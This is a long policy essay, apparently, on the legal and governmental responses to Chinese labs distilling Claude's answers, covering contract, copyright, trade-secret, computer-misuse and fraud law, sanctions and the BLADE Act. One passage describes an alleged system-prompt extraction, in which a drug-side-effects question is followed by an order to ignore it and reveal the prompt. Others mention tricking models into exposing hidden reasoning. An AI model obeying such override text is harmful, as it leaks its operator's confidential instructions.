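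The amount of the loss would be difficult to prove too. A paying distiller has already paid for the answers, so the lab would have to show how much further business it lost because of those answers rather than because of the rival's own engineering. Nobody has published a measurement of that.

### Copyright

A copyright claim needs a protected work, a claimant who owns it, and a defendant who copied it. Distillation involves copying, since the student's developer saves the teacher's answers and trains on them word for word. But American copyright protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeal court in Washington refused to protect a picture whose creator had listed a machine as its only author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A refusal to hear a case sets no national precedent, so Tiwari slightly overstates its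 effect in saying that it cemented the rule, but the labs are still left with an unhelpful ruling and no obvious way round it.

A lab's staff didn't choose the words of any particular answer, even if, as the lab might argue, they shaped the model's style through thousands of decisions. In distillation, the distiller is the customer who wrote the prompt, and that customer has at least as good a claim to authorship as the lab.

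The labs' terms also suggest that distillation isn't theft. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a lawsuit, dismissed in January 2026, involving a user who owned her outputs under OpenAI's terms. Anthropic's terms have made a similar transfer of ownership conditional on the customer's compliance, so Anthropic could argue that a distiller who breaks the terms gets no rights to the outputs. But Anthropic would then keep only the rights it had before the transfer, and it probably had none.

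Claiming copyright in the weights doesn't help a lab much either. Henderson and Lemley think weights are largely uncopyrightable, because they can be seen as a purely functional product of training. Distillation doesn't copy the weights anyway.

The closest copyright case is *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. ROSS built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court judgments, which are free for anyone to use. It trained the engine on about 25,000 memos, written by a contractor, that each paired a question with several passages. The contractor based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of points of law. ROSS then marketed its product as an alternative to Westlaw. In 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the federal appeal court in Philadelphia that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright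 and that ROSS's copying was not fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses.

ROSS argued that it had copied the headnotes only as an intermediate step and never showed them to users. The court answered that ROSS could have worked from the judgments and had used the headnotes because they were easier. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote, according to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* reports that the court also took into account the harm to a developing market in which Westlaw could license headnotes as training data.

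Anthropic's complaint against Alibaba is very nearly the same, with Claude's answers in place of the headnotes. Each complaint is that a competitor took text from a product, because that was easier than writing its own, and trained a substitute on it. But the court had to find that the headnotes were a protected work before it could consider whether copying them was fair. Claude's answers probably aren't protected, because, unlike the headnotes, they weren't written by people.

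The ruling is also narrow. It upheld a finding of infringement for 2,243 headnotes, and the case goes back to a lower court in Delaware for a trial on damages and the remaining issues. The judges distinguished ROSS's system, which only retrieved existing text, from generative AI. Critics think the court was wrong even on this simpler case. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to how the court applied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

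If a court did protect Claude's answers, a distiller could still argue fair use, citing *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025). In that case, a federal judge held that Anthropic's training of a model on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic would presumably answer, with support from *ROSS*, that a distilled model competes directly with Claude, whereas Claude doesn't replace the books it was trained on.

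Labs could also try the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. Tricking a model into revealing reasoning that it normally hides closely resembles bypassing such a lock. Henderson and Lemley expect this law to be of limited use, because the lock has to protect a copyrighted work.

### Trade secrets

A trade-secret claim doesn't require the information to have an author. The claimant must prove that it had a valuable secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant acquired or used it wrongfully. The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, calls this using "improper means", which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage, but not reverse engineering or other lawful ways of getting information.

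It is hard to call an answer secret when a lab sells it to anyone who pays. In *Trinidad*, a user claimed that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed in its chatbot. The court held that she had voluntarily given them to a company with no duty to keep them confidential, and that owning her outputs didn't make them secret. The same reasoning should apply when a lab sends an answer to a customer who may publish it. The lab has a much stronger claim that its model's weights are secret, but a distiller never gets them.

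The labs have a stronger legal case over reasoning traces. Anthropic withholds the full text and blocks attempts to extract it, which are reasonable steps to keep it secret. If Anthropic can prove that another lab sent thousands of test requests to get past these controls, that lab could hardly claim that the reasoning was public.

A lab could try to extend this to ordinary answers by relying on the number taken, and the case to cite is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife ran a free website that calculated life-insurance quotes from a confidential database. Its competitors used a bot to send more than 800,000 requests in four days, and a court found that they had taken between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes, according to Halligan (2024). The competitors used the quotes on their own sites.

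The competitors argued that anybody could have got the same quotes. In 2020 the federal appeal court in Atlanta accepted that this was true of each quote, but said the whole database could still be a secret. Compulife had allowed the public to take only as many quotes "as is humanly possible", the court said, so using a bot to take far more might be improper, even if no other law forbade it. The court drew on a 1970 case in which photographers had flown over a half-built chemical plant to discover how it worked.

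After a second trial, the same appeal court upheld the trade-secret judgment in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (Brasher, 2024). The competitors owed $184,225.87 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. The court sent Compulife's separate copyright claim back for new findings.

One competitor asked the Supreme Court to review the case. His lawyers, Diaz, Colomar Garcia and colleagues (2024), objected in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the ruling forbids a robot to do what a person may do by hand. They also noted that the website had set no limit on the number of quotes. Tiwari still treated the ruling as good law in November 2026, but it binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, so a court in California could decline to follow it.

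Anthropic counted 1.6 million exchanges a day by Alibaba, about eight times the bot's rate. But the comparison is weak in two ways. The bot copied pieces of an existing database, and enough quotes would reproduce much of it, whereas no number of Claude's answers would reproduce its weights. The "humanly possible" test also doesn't suit an API, because labs sell API access for software to use. A customer who pays for a million automated requests has permission to send them. Tiwari regards this as the gap that *Compulife* leaves open.

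The exemption for reverse engineering is another obstacle. A company may normally buy a competitor's product, take it apart and learn from it. Distillation isn't quite the same, since it produces an imitation without revealing how the original works, but it would be odd if the law let a rival discover the secret but not imitate the result. However, the exemption covers only people who obtain the product honestly, so a distiller who lied to get an account may lose it.

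*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* might have tested some of this. In February 2025 OpenEvidence accused Pathway, a competitor, of using stolen credentials to access its assistant and then tricking it into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its replies. One alleged question asked about a drug's side effects, then told the model to ignore that and give its system prompt. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway replied that asking questions through a public interface was lawful reverse engineering. Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law* reports that Pathway also said it had obtained nothing and was only benchmarking a competitor's product.

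OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway ended without a ruling on the trade-secret questions after Doximity bought Pathway, according to Gershenson and Pope (2026) in *Trade Secrets 2026*. OpenEvidence moved its claims against Pathway into its case against Doximity, where it has since dropped its trade-secret claims.

A third OpenEvidence suit is closer to distillation. In June 2025 OpenEvidence accused Veracity-Health of sending its model more than 600 carefully chosen questions and using the answers to build an imitation. It alleged breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but not trade-secret theft. Steptoe suggests this may be because anyone can observe how a model answers. Steptoe reports no ruling on these claims. If a court rules for OpenEvidence, the frontier labs will have their first useful precedent, though it will concern terms of service rather than theft.

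### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main American law against hacking. It covers people who get into a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. A company can sue under it if the intrusion cost it at least $5,000, which may include the cost of investigating.

For years, companies argued that anybody who broke their terms of service had exceeded authorised access. The Supreme Court mostly closed off that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His department forbade this, but his login gave him access to the database. The Court held that he hadn't broken the federal law, because it covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits to a person, not misusing parts they may enter.

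A paying distiller is in much the same position as Van Buren. The lab gave it a key to the API, and its only wrongdoing is how it uses the answers. Tiwari reaches the same conclusion.

Fake accounts are a harder case. Just Security suggests that computer-misuse charges may suit the Chinese campaigns better than trade-secret charges, because the operators allegedly used fraudulent credentials to get past access restrictions. A distiller's lawyer would answer that the lab itself issued the accounts, so whoever held them was authorized to use them. *Van Buren* left some room for argument about which kinds of restriction make access unauthorized. A customer whom the lab has already banned has a weaker defense. In 2016 the federal appeals court for California ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its address. That ruling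 would help Anthropic if it can prove that Alibaba switched to other accounts after a ban.

The legal case is much clearer when someone uses a stolen key, because the lab gave the key to a different company and never agreed to let the thief in. A proxy that knowingly sells stolen keys may break the same statute, which also forbids trafficking in stolen passwords with intent to defraud.

### Fraud

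To win a fraud claim, the lab must show that somebody knowingly made a false statement that mattered, and that the lab relied on it and lost something. Prosecutors bringing a criminal charge of wire fraud must prove a scheme to get money or property through lies sent over a communications network.

The distillation campaigns, as Anthropic describes them, involve many lies. An operator who claims to be a small business in Singapore when the real customer is a lab in Hangzhou is hiding a fact that would lead Anthropic to refuse the sale. Using forged identity documents or stolen credit cards is a separate crime, whether the answers train a rival model or help a student with homework.

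A distiller who used a false name but paid in full might say that it cheated nobody. *Kousisis v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2025, weakened that defence. Contractors who repaired bridges and a railway station in Philadelphia had lied about using a disadvantaged supplier. The Court held that tricking a customer into a deal can be fraud even if the fraudster doesn't intend the customer to lose money. But those contractors obtained money, whereas a distiller obtains answers, and its lawyers would argue that access to a computer service isn't "property" under the fraud statute. A distiller that used free credits or stolen cards would have a weaker defence.

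Fraud law punishes a distiller for how it got access, but may do little about the model the distiller trained. Just Security points out that prosecuting people in China would also be difficult under any statute.

### The same million answers, obtained three ways

Suppose three companies each train a model on the same million answers from Claude. If an answer averages 2,000 tokens and Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens, the set costs $10,000.

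The first company opens an account in its own name, pays the $10,000 and stays within the usage limits. The second, which Anthropic refuses to serve, spreads its requests over fake accounts and pays with stolen cards. The third never contacts Anthropic and buys saved transcripts from a proxy service.

| Claim | Paying customer | Fake accounts and stolen cards | Buyer of a reseller's transcripts |
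|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Good, unless copyright law overrides the term | Good, if Anthropic can prove who was behind the accounts | Good against the reseller; against the buyer, only if it knowingly got the reseller to break the terms |
| Copyright | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Trade secret | Weak for ordinary answers | Better, because lying is an improper means, but Anthropic still needs a secret | Depends on whether the answers hold a secret and the buyer had reason to know how the reseller got it |
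| Computer misuse | Weak after *Van Buren* | Arguable, and stronger after a ban | Weak, unless the buyer helped to arrange the access |
| Fraud | None | Strong | Strong against a reseller that lied; weak against a buyer that took no part |

All three companies could end up with the same model, yet the second has broken several laws and the third may have broken none. This is because American law mostly prohibits the lying rather than distillation itself.

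The remedies don't match the labs' complaint very well either. Anthropic's clearest loss is the second company's unpaid bill of $10,000. Even the 151 million exchanges that it attributes to Alibaba would cost only about $1.5 million on the same assumptions, which would matter little to a company that spends hundreds of millions on chips. A court order to stop selling the student model would hurt. To get one, Anthropic would do best with a claim that covers the use of the answers, which means contract or trade secrets.

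The third company is more exposed to a trade-secret claim than the table may suggest. A company can be liable for using a secret if it had reason to know that someone else got it improperly. A lab in China that buys Claude transcripts knows that Anthropic doesn't sell there, so it would struggle to claim that it suspected nothing. But if the transcripts contain only ordinary answers, the lab may not have used a secret at all.

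### Europe and China

European copyright also depends on human creativity, so the labs would probably have the same trouble there. Europe gives a separate right to companies that invest heavily in databases, but the investment must go into collecting existing data, not creating new data. American companies also don't normally qualify.

A lab's contract might be easier to enforce in Europe. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's top court considered a website that had copied Ryanair's flight data in breach of the airline's terms. It held that when neither copyright nor the database right protects a collection of data, EU database law doesn't stop the owner from restricting its use by contract. This is almost the opposite of what Henderson and Lemley argue about American law. National law still decides whether a particular term is fair and binding.

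EU trade secret law expressly allows people to study and test a publicly available product. A transparency rule in the EU's AI Act may help the labs, however. As Steptoe notes, the Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to produce a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary includes a section on synthetic data, where developers must name the commercial models that generated it. A Chinese lab that sells in Europe and trained on Claude's answers would have to disclose this or give a regulator a false account.

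Distillation may also be illegal under Chinese law. As revised in 2025, China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids a business from using fraud or bypassing technical controls to obtain data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the holder and disrupts competition. On paper, that describes the alleged campaigns better than any of the American statutes do. Anthropic would still have to persuade a Chinese court that answers generated on request are data it "holds", and that it has suffered unfair competition in China even though it refuses to sell there.

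Chinese copyright law is unlikely to help Anthropic. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture made with an AI image generator, but it treated the user who wrote the prompts as the author. If courts applied that reasoning to Claude's answers, they would treat the lab that wrote the prompts as the author.

In 2025 a Beijing court also protected a model itself, ruling in favour of Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, over a filter that turns people's faces into cartoons. A competitor's filter had used a model with nearly the same structure and weights, which the court considered unfair competition. That reasoning would clearly apply to someone who stole a frontier model's weights, but not to a distiller, which trains its own.

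## Is distillation wrong, and what should governments do about it?

Training a model on a rival's answers isn't wrong in itself, and companies that trained their own models on other people's writing are badly placed to say otherwise. But the American labs also allege conduct that is wrong however the answers are used: forging identity documents, paying with stolen cards and secretly passing customers' requests to another company. Governments should concentrate on that conduct. The main bill in Congress covers it, but would also let each lab use its own terms of service to decide what else counts as an attack.

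### The case for stopping it

The economic argument against distillation is that frontier research won't pay if rivals can copy the results cheaply. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion developing a model and then earns $100 million a month from it, after running costs, until a competitor offers something as good for less. If the competitor takes twelve months, the lab makes $200 million. If distillation cuts that to eight months, the lab loses $200 million, and its investors may not pay for the next model. Patents address much the same problem.

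Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew wide attention to this argument in the summer of 2026. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the model's release had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. Uren reports that Anthropic had already told lawmakers distillation turned American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors".

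Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, believes China is doing this deliberately. He told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that China could stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10 per cent of the cost, then use the savings to leap ahead when the American market faltered.

A lab that has relied on another company's answers hasn't had to learn how to get ahead without them. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had distilled an OpenAI model warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on the leaders.

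Nobody has shown whether distillation speeds up a rival's model by one month or four. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Investors don't seem to have been deterred so far, since Anthropic sold shares to the public two months after accusing seven Chinese labs of copying Claude.

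Distillation helps make up for a shortage of chips, so it weakens American limits on chip exports. The advocacy group FDD Action calls this a loophole that Congress should close (*Endorsements*, 2026). But the government was loosening those limits itself. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic says Alibaba had by then been running a huge distillation campaign against Claude for nearly three weeks. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China.

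Just Security bases its argument for government action on military use, citing dozens of contracts in which the Chinese military bought systems built on DeepSeek's models. If answers from American models improved DeepSeek's, the United States has a reason to object even if American labs have behaved badly themselves. This is the strongest argument for involving the government, but the contracts show only that the Chinese military uses Chinese models. How much distillation improved those models is unknown, and the same uncertainty affects the argument about lost safeguards.

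### The case for leaving it alone

Companies learn from one another's products all the time. A carmaker may buy a rival's car, take it apart and build a better one, and drivers benefit from the competition. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can use what the labs have learned. In the example above, distillation costs the lab $400 million of income, but its former customers save part of that through lower prices.

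The carmaker bought the car, however, whereas the operators Anthropic describes allegedly lied to a company that had refused to serve them. A student in Shanghai who uses a proxy service to get help with an essay tells a similar lie, and few people would call that a serious wrong. The lie seems worse when a large company tells it thousands of times to build a competing product, and worse still when the access is paid for with somebody else's credit card.

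Critics also suspect that the labs are citing national security to protect their profits. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worry about imitations that undercut their prices and take customers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the industry used a similar security argument to attract investment in AI.

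The labs' terms support this suspicion. They forbid all customers from training competing models, including start-ups in California that pose no threat to American security. But Anthropic also gives up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese companies, which a firm interested only in profit would be less likely to do, so its motives are probably mixed. It would be sensible to support measures against false accounts and be wary of any that would also shield the labs from honest American competitors.

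### Pirated books and harvested answers

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That came to about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. When Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distillation in February 2026, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Musk has acknowledged in court that his own company, xAI, has trained models on OpenAI's outputs.

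| | Anthropic and the books | Alibaba and Claude's answers, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| How the company got the text | Downloads from pirate libraries | Thousands of false accounts |
| Whether it could have bought the text honestly | Yes | No, because Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies |
| Rough cost of buying it | $10 million, at $20 a book | $1.5 million, at assumed prices |
| Whether copyright protects the text | Yes | Probably not |
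| Whether the new model replaces the original | Rarely, for a novel | Yes, if the copying works |
| What the other side has received | $1.5 billion | No compensation reported |

In both cases a rich company used text without its maker's consent and avoided a bill it could easily have afforded. Both companies could also argue that a model learns from text without republishing it. An American judge accepted a similar argument when he held that Anthropic could train on books it had obtained lawfully, and the settlement concerned how the company had obtained its other books.

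A model distilled from Claude is more likely to compete with Claude than Claude is to compete with a novel it was trained on. A reader who wants a particular novel still has to buy it after Anthropic has trained on it, but a company that can use a cheap imitation of Claude may stop paying for Claude. The difference is smaller for journalists and writers of reference books, because their readers may well ask a chatbot instead.

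Just Security stresses another difference, that authors can sue an American lab in an American court. Anthropic would struggle to collect damages from a company in China. That partly explains why Anthropic wants the government's help, but it doesn't affect whether training on somebody else's text is wrong.

The labs need a principle that permits their own training and forbids distillation. One candidate is that anyone may train on text they obtained honestly. This rules out using pirate libraries and false accounts, but it allows a customer who pays under its own name to distil Claude, which Anthropic's terms forbid. Another is that nobody may train on text without its maker's permission. This would support Anthropic's terms, but it would also rule out much of the data used to train Claude and GPT. It is therefore hypocritical for the labs to call distillation theft, but not to complain about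 fraud.

Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than xAI's admission, because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to build on. But it suggests that American developers treat distillation as ordinary engineering when the original model's developer allows it. Anthropic's February accusation raises the possibility that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude. If it did, Inkling may have indirectly learned a little from Claude.

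### China's reply

The Chinese government rejects the accusations and has promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, Tom's Hardware reports. From Beijing's point of view, the United States first restricted the chips that Chinese labs need and now objects to a technique that lets them manage with fewer.

China also has domestic reasons to defend distillation. The Straits Times reported that in January 2026 eight government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial uses. A factory that wants a small model to inspect welds can distil it from a Chinese model, so this policy doesn't depend on anyone copying Claude. Beijing could therefore act against forged documents and stolen cards without giving up distillation. Its officials said in July they were open to acting against intellectual property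 theft, and an agreement limited to fraud would test whether they will act.

If Washington imposes sanctions instead, Beijing can do little to retaliate against American AI labs directly, because they have little business in China. According to Just Security, Beijing would probably restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has before. The United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths, so a dispute between AI companies would hurt manufacturers that use them.

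### What the White House promised in April

In April 2026 the White House promised to give the labs information and advice, and to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable. The Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) called this a crackdown. Uren was unimpressed, pointing out that the administration had promised only to explore measures.

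He has mostly been right. The September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI did give the labs advice on detection and named six companies. But the government has been slow to impose penalties. In June it was due to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to Reuters reporting that Uren cites. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and blacklisting "will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had blacklisted nobody for such distillation by mid-October.

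### Sharing suspects' details

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began exchanging information about distillation in spring 2026. This is little burden for the labs, but it would be a greater one for customers whom one lab wrongly suspects, because they could lose access to all three at once.

American antitrust law limits how closely the labs can cooperate. They can probably warn each other about stolen card numbers, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement on which customers to refuse would be riskier, particularly as the labs' terms forbid customers from building competing models. An American start-up that the three biggest labs jointly refused to serve would have good grounds to complain.

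Congress could give the labs an exemption, but Senator Josh Hawley has rejected the idea. "No to them colluding any further," he said at a September hearing, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. He was talking about cooperation among AI companies in general, not distillation. The labs could avoid some of the problem by reporting suspects to the government and letting officials pass on warnings, which would also make it harder for the labs to use a shared list against an honest rival.

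### Checking customers' identities

Stricter identity checks would make false accounts more expensive but would not eliminate them. Uren describes agents who travel to poor countries and pay real people to pass live face scans.

How much this expense matters depends on how long each account survives. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba used about 3,500 accounts. If recruiting a person for each account cost $50 and each account lasted a month, replacing them would cost $175,000 a month, a small expense for a large company. If Anthropic banned each account after two hours, the campaign would need about 42,000 new accounts a day to keep up the same volume, at a cost of $2.1 million a day. Identity checks are therefore of little use unless the lab also detects distillers quickly.

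Checking every customer's identity would take up honest customers' time and intrude on their privacy, and some have no suitable documents. Labs can reduce that burden by checking only heavy users and suspicious accounts, as Anthropic broadly does. Governments don't need to require more than this, because labs already have strong reasons to protect their own models.

### Blacklists, sanctions and chips

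The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to supply a listed company with controlled goods or technology, and the department can refuse nearly every application. A listed Chinese lab would lose access to chips and other American technology, which might deter it from distilling. Listing wouldn't directly cut the lab off from Claude, since Anthropic already refuses to serve it.

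Zhipu's record suggests this deterrent is weak. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu was distilling Claude on a large scale in the summer of 2026, and in August it released a model that nearly matched Anthropic's best at one hacking task. A company already on the list also has less to lose by distilling. DeepSeek or Moonshot might respond differently, but Just Security cites evidence that listed Chinese companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

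Full blocking sanctions would freeze a company's property in the United States and ban Americans from dealing with the company. They would hurt Alibaba, which has American shareholders and operations, far more than a lab with no American business. They would also hurt those shareholders and companies that rely on Alibaba's services. But anyone who had already downloaded a Qwen model's weights would still have a working copy.

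Just Security recommends escalating in three phases:

1. The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List.
2. The President would bar American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for training, and sanction proxy operators and the individuals who ran the campaigns.
3. If the labs carried on, he would impose full blocking sanctions.

At each phase, the government would tell the labs what they had to do to get the penalties lifted. The order is sensible, and the sanctions on proxy operators are the best part because they penalise the people who sell false accounts. Uren doubts that even these sanctions would achieve much, since so many ordinary customers pay for access to American models that new proxies would replace the old ones.

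Restricting computing power may have more effect. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective three days later, that limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. It restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

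One of those people also said the labs' defences against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. The chip rule could push it into 2027. This is some of the first evidence from outside the American labs that their defences slow a rival, though it comes from one unnamed person and the defences were only part of the reason for the delay. Zhipu has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5, and claims that it performs as well as models with two to three trillion weights.

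Overseas data centres bear much of the cost of the chip rule. The Business Times reports that operators in Asia are already approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand.

None of these measures would stop Chinese labs from buying training data legally. Dagher (2026) reports in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American companies sell them data made for training AI, and argues that the government could use existing law to prevent these sales.

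### The bills in Congress

The mildest of three bills on distillation is the AI Cyber Defense Act, which Harrigan and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced in October 2026. Under the bill, NIST would work with industry to define a distillation attack and publish voluntary advice on preventing one. It would have to distinguish attacks from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. That would be useful, because the other two bills leave much of the definition to the labs. The bill is with the House science committee and sets no deadline for NIST to finish the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

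Republican Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives in April. Under the bill, the government would identify foreign distillers, publish their names and be able to sanction them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*, but the full House does not appear to have voted on it.

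The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost taxpayers $35 million by 2031, including the cost of the equivalent of five full-time employees. The office expects the bill to affect very few people and companies, and to cost American business well below $214 million a year. The estimate doesn't mention Chinese retaliation, which could cost far more. Five people is a small staff for work that includes reporting on campaigns involving millions of exchanges.

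Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a tougher version with two colleagues on 5 August. Under the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have 180 days to determine which foreign companies had attacked closed American models or sold false accounts. Within 210 days it would have to put them on the Entity List, along with any subsidiaries they own at least half of. The President would have to freeze their American property. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) describes the bill as authorising these penalties, but the text requires them unless the President certifies to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest. The bill would start close to the last of Just Security's three phases, and it sets no conditions for lifting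 the penalties.

The bill's biggest problem is its definition of an attack. The definition reasonably covers using false credentials and evading identity checks. But it also covers breaking a term of service that forbids training on a model's answers, however small the scale, and even if the customer has paid and told no lies. A lab could therefore widen a federal sanctions law by rewriting its own terms of service.

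Suppose a Canadian student in Toronto trains a small translation model on a few thousand of Claude's answers, in breach of such a term, and publishes it for free. Under the bill, the student would count as an attacker and in principle face the same penalties as Alibaba. The bill covers only foreigners and treats anyone located in the United States as American, so it would not apply to a student who did the same in Boston, or to xAI. The Commerce Department would probably never pursue a student, but researchers who build open models might reasonably prefer not to rely on that.

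Congress could fix this by removing breach of terms from the definition. False accounts and evasion of identity checks, which make up most of what Anthropic alleges, would still count. Neither version clearly covers a company that only buys saved transcripts, since the buyer may not have extracted anything itself.

The required assessment is the most valuable part of the bill. The Commerce Department would have to estimate the number of attempted attacks over two years, examine how reliable detection methods are, and assess the economic and security damage. It would send Congress an unclassified report, possibly with a classified annex. Nobody outside the labs has published anything like this. As drafted, the bill makes the report and the blacklisting due on the same day. Congress could instead order the assessment now and decide on compulsory sanctions after reading it.

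Hagerty introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act) in the Senate, and it went to the banking committee the same day (U.S. Senate, 2026). In November lawmakers circulated parts of it as possible additions to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating in early December. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports, but that support doesn't commit them to sanctions for distillation. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and since two of the BLADE Act's four sponsors are Democrats, someone will probably reintroduce it.
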